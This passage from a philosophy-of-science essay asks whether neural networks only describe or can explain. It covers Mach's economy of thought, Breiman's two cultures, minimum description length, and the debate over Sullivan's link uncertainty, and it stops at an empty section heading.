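Several physicists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries thought that nothing in science does more than describe. On this view, Newton's theory is a very compact description, and a neural network that predicts well is a longer one. Saying that a network "only describes" is therefore a criticism only if something else in science does more.

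### Kirchhoff, Mach and Duhem

Gustav Kirchhoff opened his 1876 textbook on mechanics by saying that the task of mechanics is to describe the motions that occur in nature, completely and in the simplest way. Many physicists would have said that mechanics studies forces, the causes of motion. Kirchhoff gave no argument for leaving out causes. Videira suggests in *Kirchhoff e os fundamentos da mecânica* that he wanted to avoid a debate with philosophers, especially idealists and followers of Hegel.

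According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach*, Mach argued that scientific laws are efficient, well-organized summaries of experience and do not reveal hidden essences. He called this the economy of thought. One of his examples was refraction. Someone could record how far light bends on entering water at each angle, but it is easier to remember that the sine of the angle in air is 1.33 times the sine of the angle in water, and to calculate particular cases when needed. For example, an angle of 30 degrees in air becomes 22 degrees in water, and 60 becomes 41.

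In a 1906 book, Pierre Duhem argued that a physical theory is a set of mathematical propositions, deduced from a few principles, that represents experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He denied that such a theory is an explanation, because he took explaining to mean reaching the reality beneath the appearances. He left that task to metaphysics, and argued that if physics depended on metaphysics, physicists with different metaphysical views could never agree.

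These positivists, who wanted science to keep to observable facts and the relations among them, had a good reply to anyone who cites Newton's derivation of Kepler's third law as an explanation. Newton derived the law from a force that falls off as the square of the distance, but he admitted that he couldn't say what causes that force. Physicists later derived the inverse-square law as an approximation from general relativity, but they accept general relativity's equations because they fit. Each step replaces a description with a wider one. A positivist would regard both the law of gravitation and a neural network as descriptions, though the law is far more economical. It has one fitted constant and covers tides, planets and falling apples, while a network may have a billion parameters and cover a single data set.

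Mach's opposition to atomism shows a drawback of this policy. By about 1910, Jean Perrin's measurements on tiny particles suspended in water had convinced most physicists that atoms exist. A positivist can say that physicists accepted atoms because the idea tied together many measurements, but those who believed in atoms early had more reason to look for those measurements.

### Breiman's two cultures

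Statisticians had a version of this argument when Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided them into two cultures. Members of the first, about 98% of the profession by his estimate, assume that a fairly simple random process produced the data, such as a straight line plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm, neural networks included, that predicts well on held-out data. Neyman had separated explanatory models from formulas that merely fit, and Breiman complained that his colleagues kept mistaking such formulas for explanatory models, so that their conclusions were about the model's mechanism, which might not be nature's.

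The usual checks rarely show that a model is wrong. In a simulated problem with seven input variables, Breiman found that standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relation was extremely curved. Many different models can also pass the checks. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from thirty, and many of the resulting equations often fit within 1% of the best one but imply that different variables matter. Neural networks have the same problem. Breiman trained a small one 100 times from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

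Breiman's main example used records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard model in medicine, was wrong 17.4% of the time and ranked variables 7 and 11 as the most important. With only those two variables, its error was 22.9%, worse than assuming that everyone survives. A random forest, which takes a vote among many partly random decision trees, had an error of 12.3%. Breiman then shuffled one variable at a time among the patients, and the forest's error rose most for variables 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time.

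Breiman wasn't a strict positivist. He wanted to understand the mechanism behind the data, and concluded that more accurate predictors give more reliable information about it. He therefore advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand the mechanism. But his hepatitis example doesn't establish the mechanism. Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and shuffling a column of records changes the forest's inputs without changing anything in a patient, so a doctor can't learn from the forest which of the two to treat, if either.

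David Cox, in a published reply, accepted that a black box may be best for short-term forecasts of floods or the economy. But scientists often need predictions for conditions unlike those in their data. Cox gave the example of predicting how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Breiman agreed that in such cases it is reasonable to build a model partly from knowledge of the subject. Another commentator, from a credit-scoring company, pointed out that accurate models fail when conditions change, and Breiman answered that one should use data from the new conditions. That is good advice for a lender, but nobody can collect data on the effects of a policy before someone has tried it.

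Bradley Efron replied that prediction alone is only occasionally enough. The post office needs only a program that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys ultimately aim to find causes. Breiman answered that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists take the best model and extract what they can from it, accepting general relativity although it is much harder to understand than Newton's equations. The comparison is slightly too favourable to black boxes, since relativity starts from a few principles that physicists can state and reason from. A retrospective on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020) credits Cox and Efron with noticing that causes were missing from Breiman's programme. It still calls his enthusiasm for prediction justified, given what researchers have since learned about combining machine learning with causal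 models.

Twenty years later, Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, largely sided with Cox and Efron. Cross-validation relies on new data being like the test data. Kass finds this appropriate in many business and technology settings but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where lasting results are those that researchers confirm across different instruments, experiments and even species.

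Yet Kass is closer to Mach than Breiman was in one respect, because Kass doesn't require a statistical model to state how the data arose, only to describe their regularity and variability well enough for a purpose. A good example is Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, 12 of which either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written. They fitted distributions to the counts of 165 words in papers of known authorship, and the results favoured Madison decisively for ten of the disputed papers and strongly for the other two. The model described Madison's habits well enough to answer a historical question, even though he didn't write by drawing words from a distribution.

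### Norvig's answer to Chomsky

At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that people who fit statistical models to language count approximating "unanalyzed data" as success. He had earlier compared gathering observations without explanatory principles to collecting butterflies. In a reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), the computer scientist Peter Norvig argues that accurate description has always made up most of science. As a rough check, he looked through the titles and abstracts in then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell*, and the 2010 Nobel Prizes. He judged that every item was more about accurate modelling than about insight, although all had some of both. Even Newton's law of gravitation is a "trained model" by Norvig's definition, because experimenters estimate its constant from noisy data.

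Simple rules can also be wrong. In a trillion words of English, "I before E" picks the right order 79.3% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75.3%, because words like "science" and "ancient" outnumber the words the exception was meant for. Norvig grants that a bigger table of letter statistics could be far more accurate and still give no concise insight into spelling. Such insight would take a model that includes phonemes and the language each word came from.

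Norvig gives the example of the US Supreme Court, whose justices all shake hands with one another when they convene. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the number of handshakes among n justices, since each justice shakes n − 1 hands and this counts every handshake twice. A table for n from 0 to 9, ending in 36, gives the same numbers. Norvig says that the formula and the table are the same theory, the same function from n to handshakes, and that any preference between them must rest on something other than the theory itself.

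But Norvig also explains why we might prefer the formula to the table. If Congress adds a tenth justice, the formula gives 45 handshakes, while the table stops at nine justices. Someone who understands why the formula holds can also work out cases that neither the formula nor the table covers. After a hockey game, for example, each player shakes hands only with the other team, so two teams of nine make 9 × 9 = 81 handshakes. Woodward requires an explanation to support this kind of reasoning about new cases, and we lose that if we identify a theory with its function over the observed cases.

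Norvig leaves the deepest "why" questions, such as why gravity works the way it does, to religion, myth and philosophy. Duhem set nearly the same limit on science. But many less deep "why" questions are still scientific. Norvig himself says in his essay, for example, that the gravity of the Sun and Moon explains the tides.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, extend the case for description to the brain. They suggest that brains, like networks, adjust enormous numbers of connections until these fit the world, while remaining "blind—like evolution—to the underlying rules and causes". If they are right, an animal can manage very well with description alone. A later study of newborn chicks, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, adds that the fitted models are complex but the idea of fitting is simple. According to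 *Artificial neural networks are more similar to the brain than we thought*, Hasson and Nastase acknowledge that direct fit falls short for calculus, where people apply the same rules across very different contexts, so it may be a better account of how a physicist catches a ball than of how she calculates its path.

### Measuring economy in bits

Mach's economy was a loose idea, but there is now a standard way to measure it. Under the minimum description length principle, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, trace to information theory, the best model of some data is the one with the smallest total

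L(model) + L(data given model),

where L is a length in bits. The first term charges for a complicated model and the second for whatever the model fails to predict.

The handshake formula, n(n − 1)/2, takes 56 bits at seven bits per character. The ten numbers in the table lie between 0 and 36, so they take about 5.2 bits each, or 52 in all, slightly less than the formula. For a court of up to 99 justices, the table would take about 1,200 bits and the formula would still take 56.

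By this measure, a network at first looks worse than no model at all. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) imagine that Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR10, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob. With ten classes and no model, this takes 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000 bits. A network could shorten the message, because a label it gives probability p takes only −log₂p bits, which is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9, compared with 3.32 for a blind guess. But Alice must also send Bob the network. A million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the labels alone. The parameters of one accurate network took more than 428 million bits. Another still took more than 14 million after being compressed with methods that engineers use to fit networks on phones.

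Blier and Ollivier avoided this problem with a prequential code, in which Alice never sends a parameter. She and Bob agree beforehand on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed, and both of them train the same network on those labels. They use its probabilities to encode the next batch in fewer bits, then retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat this until all the labels are sent. Bob can then train the final network himself. The total was 45,300 bits, 27% of the uncompressed length, with a network that was 93% accurate on test images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the labels took 4,100 bits instead of 199,000.

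The parameter list was so long because it spelled out millions of numbers that Bob can regenerate from the labels and the agreed procedure. Yang and colleagues point out that every bit in the prequential code encodes a label, yet Bob ends up with the network. They measure the network's share of the code by the regret, which is the code's total length minus the number of bits the labels would have needed if Bob had started with the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area under the learning curve and above its final level, so a network that learns from few examples has a short description. Yang and colleagues proved that, when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its parameters, given the training procedure. In their experiments, regret also had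 correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error.

The positivist can use this to answer the experiment in which networks fitted random labels. Such labels are easy to fit but can't be compressed. A counting argument in Blier and Ollivier puts the chance that any code saves more than 21 of the labels' 166,000 bits below one in a million. A network that has memorized noise is therefore a bad description, however well it fits.

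The low totals depend on what Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, which isn't counted. Blier and Ollivier found that changing the training procedure changed the code length for the same architecture. Le Mouël and colleagues note that networks embody geometric and statistical assumptions even when nobody states them as hypotheses. The total for Newton's formula similarly leaves out the algebra Bob must already know.

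### Whether a short description explains

Blier and Ollivier cite the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that "comprehension is compression". Kepler's third law is a good test of it. For planets of the Sun, T² = a³ fits as well as T² = a³/M, because M, the star's mass in solar masses, is always 1. T² = a³ is two characters (14 bits) shorter, so it is the better description by this measure, even though it fails for planets of stars with a different mass.

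The positivist will fairly reply that we should have counted more data. Without the star's mass, M, the predicted periods at other stars can be far off, and correcting one period to four digits takes roughly a dozen bits. Two such corrections offset the extra characters needed to include M. When tides and falling apples are counted too, Newton's theory gives a much shorter description of the data. This argument is close to Kitcher's account of explanation as unification, but it measures unification in bits. It is also closer to Mach, who wanted to summarize experience as a whole and not one table.

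However, this view shares the unification account's problem with the direction of explanation, since a list of flagpole heights and shadow lengths is equally short whichever we calculate from the other.

Mach valued laws because they spare people memory and effort, not because they save bits. The 45,300-bit code is an economical way to send labels, but to use it Bob has to retrain a network over and over on thousands of pictures, and at the end he still can't say what makes a picture a cat.

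### The Babylonians and the Ionians

Toulmin (1961), in *Foresight and Understanding*, argued that science must aim at more than prediction, because Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses without understanding them. They used arithmetic and long records. One of their cycles, now called the saros, is 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, after which eclipses repeat in much the same pattern. The Ionian philosophers had physical theories of the heavens but could not predict eclipses. Anaximander, for example, is supposed to have thought that the Sun was an opening in a wheel of fire, and that an eclipse happened when the opening became blocked.

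(Thales, an Ionian, is famous for predicting an eclipse, which would spoil the contrast. But Herodotus reports only that Thales named the year as a limit, and the blog Kiwi Hellenist (2017) calls it "a colossal stretch" to turn this into a predicted eclipse.)

An instrumentalist, who judges theories purely as tools for prediction, can reply that the Ionians didn't understand eclipses either. Their theories were false, and later Greek astronomers used the Babylonians' records and cycles instead. The correct theory, in which the Moon passes in front of the Sun or into the Earth's shadow, also predicted more. It shows where on Earth a solar eclipse will be visible, and it works for the moons of Jupiter. What Toulmin calls understanding may just be a description that covers more cases.

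I think this answer is right about the Ionians but incomplete about the theory that replaced them. The Moon's orbit is tilted by about 5 degrees relative to the Earth's, which is why most new moons pass without an eclipse. The geometry implies that without the tilt there would be a solar eclipse every month. No record of eclipses, however long, contains that result. An instrumentalist can dismiss it because nobody is going to change the Moon's orbit. Cox's question about X-rays has the same form, but it is much harder to dismiss because doctors can use fewer X-rays.

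Neural networks have revived the dispute. Le Mouël and colleagues see in deep learning an old temptation "to equate regularity with law, correlation with explanation, and performance with understanding". Mach would have accepted equating regularity with law as a considered position. Ross King raises a more practical difficulty in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, which also discusses networks in relation to logical positivism, the twentieth-century movement that built on Mach. People usually choose a predictive model's problem, inputs, outputs and measure of success, and the model does not necessarily produce explanatory hypotheses or decisive experiments. Even a purely descriptive science would still need somebody to decide what to observe next.

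King's two best-known robots do this differently. Adam, which studied yeast genes, expressed competing hypotheses in logical form and chose experiments to distinguish between them. Eve, built for drug discovery, focuses more on searching efficiently through compounds, using machine learning to pick the next ones to test based on the results so far. A positivist could run a laboratory on Eve's method, at least when the aim is to find a compound that works.

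## The view that an opaque network can explain once its link to the world is supported

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan accepts that science should explain as well as predict, but argues that scientists can understand a phenomenon with the help of a network whose workings they cannot follow. When they fail to, she thinks the main reason is a lack of evidence that what the network relies on is what operates in the world. She calls this lack link uncertainty, and thinks it matters more than the opacity that critics of black boxes complain about.

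### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan starts with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether individual preferences alone, without institutional racism, could make neighbourhoods racially segregated. He put two types of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. Each coin stands for a household that wants at least 30% of its neighbours to be of its own type and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. After enough rounds, the households stop moving and the board is segregated.

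The preference is mild, since a household with eight neighbours stays if at least three are of its own type. If two equally large groups start out mixed at random, the chance that a household has fewer than three such neighbours, and so a reason to move, is 37/256, or about 14%. But when a household leaves, others of its type nearby lose a similar neighbour, and some of them then have a reason to move too.

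The rule alone is enough to explain how the simulation works. Schelling wanted to explain how segregation could come about from preferences alone, so he also had to say what the coins and squares stand for. The result is a how-possibly explanation, an account of a mechanism that could produce segregation. To explain why real cities are segregated (a how-actually explanation), one also needs evidence that people in those cities move because of such preferences. Nobody had that evidence when Schelling introduced the model. In the early 1990s W. A. V. Clark tested it and found limited support for the idea that preferences are one actual cause. If Clark had found that institutional racism caused all the segregation, Schelling's model would not explain segregation in any real city, even though its rule would be just as easy to follow.

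### What scientists can leave unopened

A transparent model can therefore fail to explain. Sullivan also argues that an opaque one can succeed, and her simplest example is a computer routine for factorials. The factorial of 7 is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. A recursive program computes this as 7 times the factorial of 6, and the factorial of 6 as 6 times that of 5, until it reaches 1 and multiplies back up. An iterative program keeps a running product: 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, 720, 5,040. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which program the computer runs, because the choice doesn't affect the explanation of the climate. Sullivan calls this an implementation black box.

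Schelling's model has such boxes too. The explanation doesn't depend on whether somebody runs the model on a computer or a Go board, or on which squares a particular coin passes through on its way to the final pattern. But if we knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we could not use the model to explain segregation, because we would not know that preferences had anything to do with it.

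Sullivan argues that neural networks are not this opaque. Engineers choose the architecture and the training method, and they test the result on new data. They can also make a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. Such a map can show, for example, that a network trained to tell wolves from dogs is using the snow in the background. In Sullivan's view, this is enough knowledge of the model to make understanding possible, but whether anyone gains that understanding depends on how well the model's link to the world is supported.

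### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan supports this view by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque but differ in how much outside evidence links them to their subject.

Researchers at Mount Sinai trained Deep Patient on the medical records of more than 700,000 people. They used records from 1980 to 2013 to predict which of 78 medical problems doctors would diagnose in 76,214 patients in 2014. Deep Patient raised predictive accuracy by 15%, and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. One of its makers, Joel Dudley, said of such models that "we don't know how they work". Deep Patient did badly on diabetes without complications, which should have been easy to predict. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so they could learn little about a patient from knowing that the patient had been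 tested. That suggests Deep Patient partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, and not only the course of a disease. Sullivan concludes that it supplies how-possibly explanations and hypotheses to test, but can't yet explain why a patient falls ill.

A second network classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless, and its makers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Its link to the world is much better supported, because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. They decide whether to take a biopsy largely by eye. So a doctor can use the network to explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy, at least if the patient is white, since the training images were mostly of white skin.

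The third network classifies people as gay or straight from photographs of their faces. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang took the photographs from white Americans' profiles on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, the network picked out the gay man 91% of the time. For women the figure was 83%. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that sexual orientation depends on exposure to hormones before birth, which would also shape the face. But they noted that many of the features the network tracked were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for a dating profile, which hormones in the womb don't determine. Sullivan adds that the other evidence on the theory is largely unfavourable, so the network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

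The comparison makes a good case that outside evidence matters, but it is less clear that the melanoma network explains a phenomenon. A mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, not its cause, so the network indicates the disease roughly as a barometer indicates a storm. It helps a doctor justify a biopsy, but the doctor doesn't learn from it why the cells became cancerous.

### Räz and Beisbart's objections

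Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart, two philosophers of science, agree with Sullivan that a network needs a link to its subject, but they disagree that our current understanding of networks is enough. They point out that the three cases can't settle this because all three networks are equally opaque. Comparing them may show that the link matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too.

They next criticize the comparison with factorials. Anyone who uses a factorial routine knows exactly which function it computes and can state it in a line. A network that classifies handwritten digits is different. If its images are 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, or about 10²³⁶, and the standard collection of digits has labels for 70,000. Most of the possible images are noise, but the ones that people would recognize as digits are still far too many to list, and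 nobody has a short rule that picks them out. So we don't know the correct function in the way we know the factorial. We don't know the network's own function in that way either, since researchers often can't predict how its output will change when they alter the image slightly. Schelling's model also differs from the network, because he chose its rules himself and could reason about them.

Räz and Beisbart also think that Sullivan expects too much of saliency maps. A basic saliency map shows, for one particular image, how quickly the network's output changes as each pixel changes. Suppose the output is the product of two pixel values, x₁x₂. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, a small change in x₂ affects the output but a small change in x₁ doesn't, so the map highlights only the second pixel. When the values are swapped, it highlights only the first. Neither map shows that the output depends on both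 pixels together. To learn how a large network behaves in general, one might need an enormous number of such maps.

Some saliency maps don't meet even that modest standard. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks. They scrambled a network's learned parameters, and separately trained a network on scrambled labels. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change in both cases, but several widely used methods produced much the same convincing pictures as before. A saliency map can still expose a network that uses snow to recognize wolves, but a map that highlights the wolf doesn't prove the network is sound.

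The last objection concerns the word "understanding". Philosophers distinguish explanatory understanding, or understanding why something is the case, from objectual understanding, or grasping how the things in a domain are related. A good classification of species, for instance, can improve someone's objectual understanding of animals without explaining anything. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can help in this weaker way, by revealing correlations or suggesting where to look next. They deny that Sullivan's examples amount to explanatory understanding, and they doubt that all of her how-possibly explanations are about the phenomenon. Sullivan writes, for example, that Deep Patient can explain how it is possible to predict many diseases with a single model. That explanation is about prediction, whereas Schelling's model was used to answer a question about cities.

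Räz and Beisbart hope that mathematics will help. They think that a network proven to have a low error even in the worst case probably wouldn't rely on misleading correlations. This seems too hopeful, at least for the usual theorems, which assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. A misleading correlation can be reliable within that source, as one was in a hospital's data on pneumonia.

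### The asthma patients

*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) discusses a case in which researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and let the others recover at home. An opaque neural network was the most accurate model. But a more readable rule-based model trained on the same data predicted a very low risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. These patients were surviving because doctors sent them straight to intensive care.

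Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% die at home, while 10% of other patients die in either place. A network trained on records from a hospital that gives asthmatic patients intensive care would correctly rate them as the safer group, and it would pass any test on new records from that hospital. A doctor who used it to decide whom to send home would send the asthmatic patients home and raise their death rate from 5% to 20%.

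The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network. Sullivan sees this as a case of link uncertainty. The correlation was real, but the data came from patients who had been treated, and the doctors needed to know about patients who had not. Räz and Beisbart can also cite the case, because the researchers discovered the problem by reading the rules of a model they could understand. Both readings are partly right. Without the readable model, the researchers might never have noticed the pattern. But to see what was wrong with it, they needed to know how the hospital treated asthma, which they would not have learned from the network's parameters.

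Sullivan also allows here that opacity can do harm. She says the problem of opacity depends on link uncertainty, and that the network's opacity was a greater barrier because its link was so weak. This is more moderate than the claim that transparency isn't needed, and closer to what Räz and Beisbart say about how opacity and link uncertainty interact.

### What Sullivan's replies leave standing

Sullivan's fullest defence, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), replies to two other critics, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, but much of it also bears on the factorial objection. It separates an algorithm's goal from the way the algorithm achieves that goal. For example, if a program draws a map of the New York subway, we have to know that it is supposed to draw the subway, and its map has to connect the right stations. It doesn't matter for that purpose whether the program computes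 the connections with a picture or with a list of equations. Similarly, we must know a neural network's goal, such as identifying melanomas, but we can often do without the details of how the network achieves it.

Knowing what the engineers wanted a network to do helps only so far, because it doesn't specify the function they got. Someone who knows what a factorial is can check any answer the routine gives, but knowing that a network is meant to identify melanomas doesn't reveal which moles it will get wrong, or whether it is responding to the mole or to something else in the picture.

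Sullivan's stronger reply is that what people need to know depends on what they want to understand. The programming language may matter a lot to someone studying why the software crashes, but it is irrelevant to the study of skin cancer. So there can be no general list of the internal details that matter. She says her original paper didn't try to settle how much scientists must know about a network. She also says they can often check a network from outside, by comparing it with other models or seeing whether different interpretability methods pick out the same features.

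She also says that a model need not itself be an explanation. In work with Insa Lawler, she argued that models induce explanations. A network points to a possible cause, other research confirms it, and the two together give understanding. She adds that until that research is done, most networks in science provide only how-possibly explanations.

After these exchanges, Sullivan can still say that nobody needs to trace every weight in a network, and that tracing them all would not make up for missing evidence about the world. Räz and Beisbart can still say that scientists need to know which features a network uses but often don't, and that the three examples do not explain why anyone has a disease. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether existing methods usually reveal the important features well enough, which Sullivan believes and Räz and Beisbart do not.

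### How a network learned and what it learned

In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished two things people may mean when they call a network opaque. They may mean that they can't follow how it learned, that is, how training adjusted so many parameters, or that they don't know what it learned about the data. Much like Sullivan, Boge thinks we can often live with the first kind of ignorance, but he thinks the second gets in the way of understanding the world.

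One of Boge's examples comes from particle physics. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained networks to recognize collisions that had produced a new particle, using simulated data. Some inputs were close to the detector's raw measurements, such as the momentum of each track. Others were quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. If a particle decays into two fragments of negligible mass, with energies E₁ and E₂ and an angle θ between them, its mass M in matching units is given by

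M² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ).

Two fragments that fly off in opposite directions with an energy of 62.5 each come from a particle of mass 125. Without calculated quantities such as this mass, older methods did much worse, but the deep network did almost as well. Baldi's team concluded that the network was learning the information in those quantities on its own.

Physicists could work this out because they had written the simulation and knew which quantities to look for. In a search for something new, they might not be able to. A network could flag a group of strange collisions using a quantity that physics has no name for, leaving physicists with a discovery they didn't know how to think about. Boge expects this to happen most easily with networks that sort data without labels, because labels at least build the scientists' own concepts into the categories.

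Boge also explains why this is harder with networks than with ordinary models. In the equation for a mass on a spring, each symbol stands for something, such as friction or the spring's stiffness. A network's weights have no such meaning when training begins, and usually nobody assigns them one afterwards. Scientists interpret the inputs and outputs, then have to find out what the network represents and connect that to a mechanism they know about from elsewhere.

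### Toy models and phenomenological models

If Boge is right, Schelling's board is an odd thing to compare with a neural network. Philosophers call the board a toy model, meaning an extremely simple and unrealistic one. Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that the comparison makes networks look more explanatory than they are. Jensen prefers to class them as phenomenological models, which capture regularities in observations without giving the mechanism behind them, as Balmer's formula does for the spectral lines of hydrogen.

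Schelling started with a mechanism and needed evidence that it operated in real cities. The makers of Deep Patient had evidence from hundreds of thousands of real patients, but they didn't yet have a mechanism to test for in those patients. Jensen therefore replaces link uncertainty with "mechanism uncertainty", which is uncertainty about the causes that lie between the quantities a network relates.

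Balmer's formula supports Jensen's point, because its close link to the measurements did not make it an explanation. Sullivan could answer that she meant a different kind of link, since she writes of connecting the causes or dependencies that a model uncovers to those in the phenomenon. On that reading, a missing mechanism is one form of link uncertainty. But then "how-possibly explanation" overstates what Deep Patient provides. It identifies things that occur together, and someone still has to propose how one could lead to the other.

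Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare networks with phenomenological models. They argue that people who build machine-learning models can mostly ignore their field's theories. That is part of the appeal of these models, and part of the reason they end up without a mechanism. Researchers can't rely on the data to supply one either. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms usually produce essentially the same relationships wherever there are observations, at least when the data have many variables that measure their subject only indirectly. Medical records are a clear example of such data.

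### Beisbart's conditions

Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* sets out what it would take for someone to understand an event by predicting it with a network. The person must have an explanation of the event that is correct, at least in central respects. They must also accept the explanation, have good reason to accept it, and be able to draw conclusions from it. Beisbart leaves open what makes an argument explanatory, which could be a law, a cause, a mechanism, or a pattern that unifies many phenomena.

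He applies these conditions to what he calls the simple setting, in which scientists train an ordinary network, run it, and get a prediction. Suppose a network forecasts a thunderstorm. We can write its forecast as an argument:

1. At noon, temperature, pressure and the other inputs have these values.
2. The weather six hours later depends on those values in the way the network's function says.
3. So there will be a thunderstorm at six o'clock.

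The argument may be sound, but it is unclear whether the second premise is an explanation. It might break down into laws of physics plus some bookkeeping, or it might be a collection of correlations that happen to work. The scientists who trained the network can't tell which from the training alone. Someone who runs a conventional weather simulation can know that it uses the laws of fluid motion, because its programmers put them in, even if the program is too complicated to follow.

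If the scientists don't have an explanation, they don't meet the other conditions either. They can believe that the network contains an explanation, but that doesn't give them the explanation, just as believing that Berta knows where the party is doesn't tell them where it is. They can also change the inputs and see what the network predicts, which resembles reasoning about what would have happened. Beisbart doubts that this counts as understanding, since the scientists have no explanation to reason from.

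Sometimes researchers do show that a network contains a law. Beisbart discusses a network trained on the orbits of the planets, from which Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But the team had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network's design. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He admits that we could reasonably infer that a network tracks laws or causes if it succeeded across an extremely broad range of phenomena, but in 2025 he thought existing networks were too narrow to support that inference.

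Beisbart also has doubts about link uncertainty. Very strong evidence that a network tracks real correlations would support the link in one sense, but we still might not have an explanation. We would have to ask whether the network contains anything that could explain the phenomenon, which Beisbart regards as a separate matter from link uncertainty, and, if it does, whether that is the actual explanation. He allows that the second question may count as link uncertainty, but finds Sullivan's definition unclear on the point. His argument is close to Jensen's objection, but it allows that a network may contain a mechanism nobody has found yet.

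### Whether the evidence does all the explaining

Sullivan considers an objection to her own view. If scientists must confirm a model's link to the world by other means, perhaps what they find is the whole explanation and they no longer need the model. She replies that Schelling's model remained useful after Clark's studies. She adds that even if models are only temporary tools, opacity still wouldn't be what stops them from helping.

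We can test the first reply by removing the model and seeing what is left. Without Schelling's model, Clark's studies show that many people prefer to have some neighbours of their own race, but not why such mild preferences should divide a whole city. The model supplies that step, so it is part of the explanation. The melanoma network does worse on this test, because removing it leaves intact everything doctors know about moles and cancer. They lose only a quick and accurate verdict on a particular mole.

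Deep Patient would probably be in the same position even if its predictions led to a medical breakthrough. If it predicted a high risk of a disease for people who took a certain drug, and a trial then showed that the drug causes the disease, the explanation would be the drug's effect. Deep Patient would have led to the discovery, which is different from providing the explanation. Eamon Duede, for example, separates the use of networks in discovery from their use in justification.

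A network can also explain something by imitating another model that explains it. Helen Meskhidze describes a network that cosmologists trained to imitate simulations of how matter spread through the universe. They can run it many times to learn which values of certain physical constants would produce the universe we see. They have good reason to trust the network because the simulations contain the physics. But the simulations could explain anything the network can, only more slowly.

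Beisbart gives a more favourable example from climate science. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger trained a random forest on monthly temperatures and on the factors that warm or cool the atmosphere. The forest reproduced the observed warming only when its inputs included the human contribution. If the forest represents the climate accurately, this is evidence that human activity is one of the causes of the warming. Researchers can use this method without knowing how the forest works internally, but they must know that they haven't left out another cause that changes along with the human contribution. Knüsel and Baumberger knew this from physics. The result identifies a cause but doesn't show how it warms the planet.

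In one kind of case, the evidence that supports a network can't replace it. Suppose doctors can give two drugs together, each at any of ten doses, and a network predicts the recovery rate for each of the hundred combinations. Researchers choose 20 combinations at random from those that nobody has tried, run trials, and find that the network was right about all 20. If it were wrong about 15 of the hundred, the chance of its being right about all 20 would be less than 3%. The trials give good reason to trust the network's other 80 predictions, but only the network provides those predictions.

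A doctor could then use the network to say that a group of patients recovered faster because they received dose seven of the second drug, and that they would have done worse on dose four, even if no trial had included either combination. On Woodward's account, that is an explanation, though a shallow one, and the network supplies part of it without anyone having to examine how the network works inside. Craver would still want to know what the drugs do in the body, and Beisbart would ask whether the doctor can reason about the doses without running the network again. Deep Patient is not supported by such trials, and for many of its inputs it is hard to imagine one, since nobody expects that removing a blood test from a patient's file would prevent diabetes.

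## The view that the explanation lies in how the network was built and trained

Even when nobody can follow what a trained network does, its makers know what task they trained it on, how they arranged its units and which rule adjusted its weights. Some psychologists and neuroscientists think the explanation lies in these choices, and that we can therefore learn something from the network without interpreting its weights. For example, if a network that learns to recognize objects comes to resemble the part of the brain that recognizes objects, the task and the general design may explain why that part of the brain is the way it is.

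### Connectionist models of the mind

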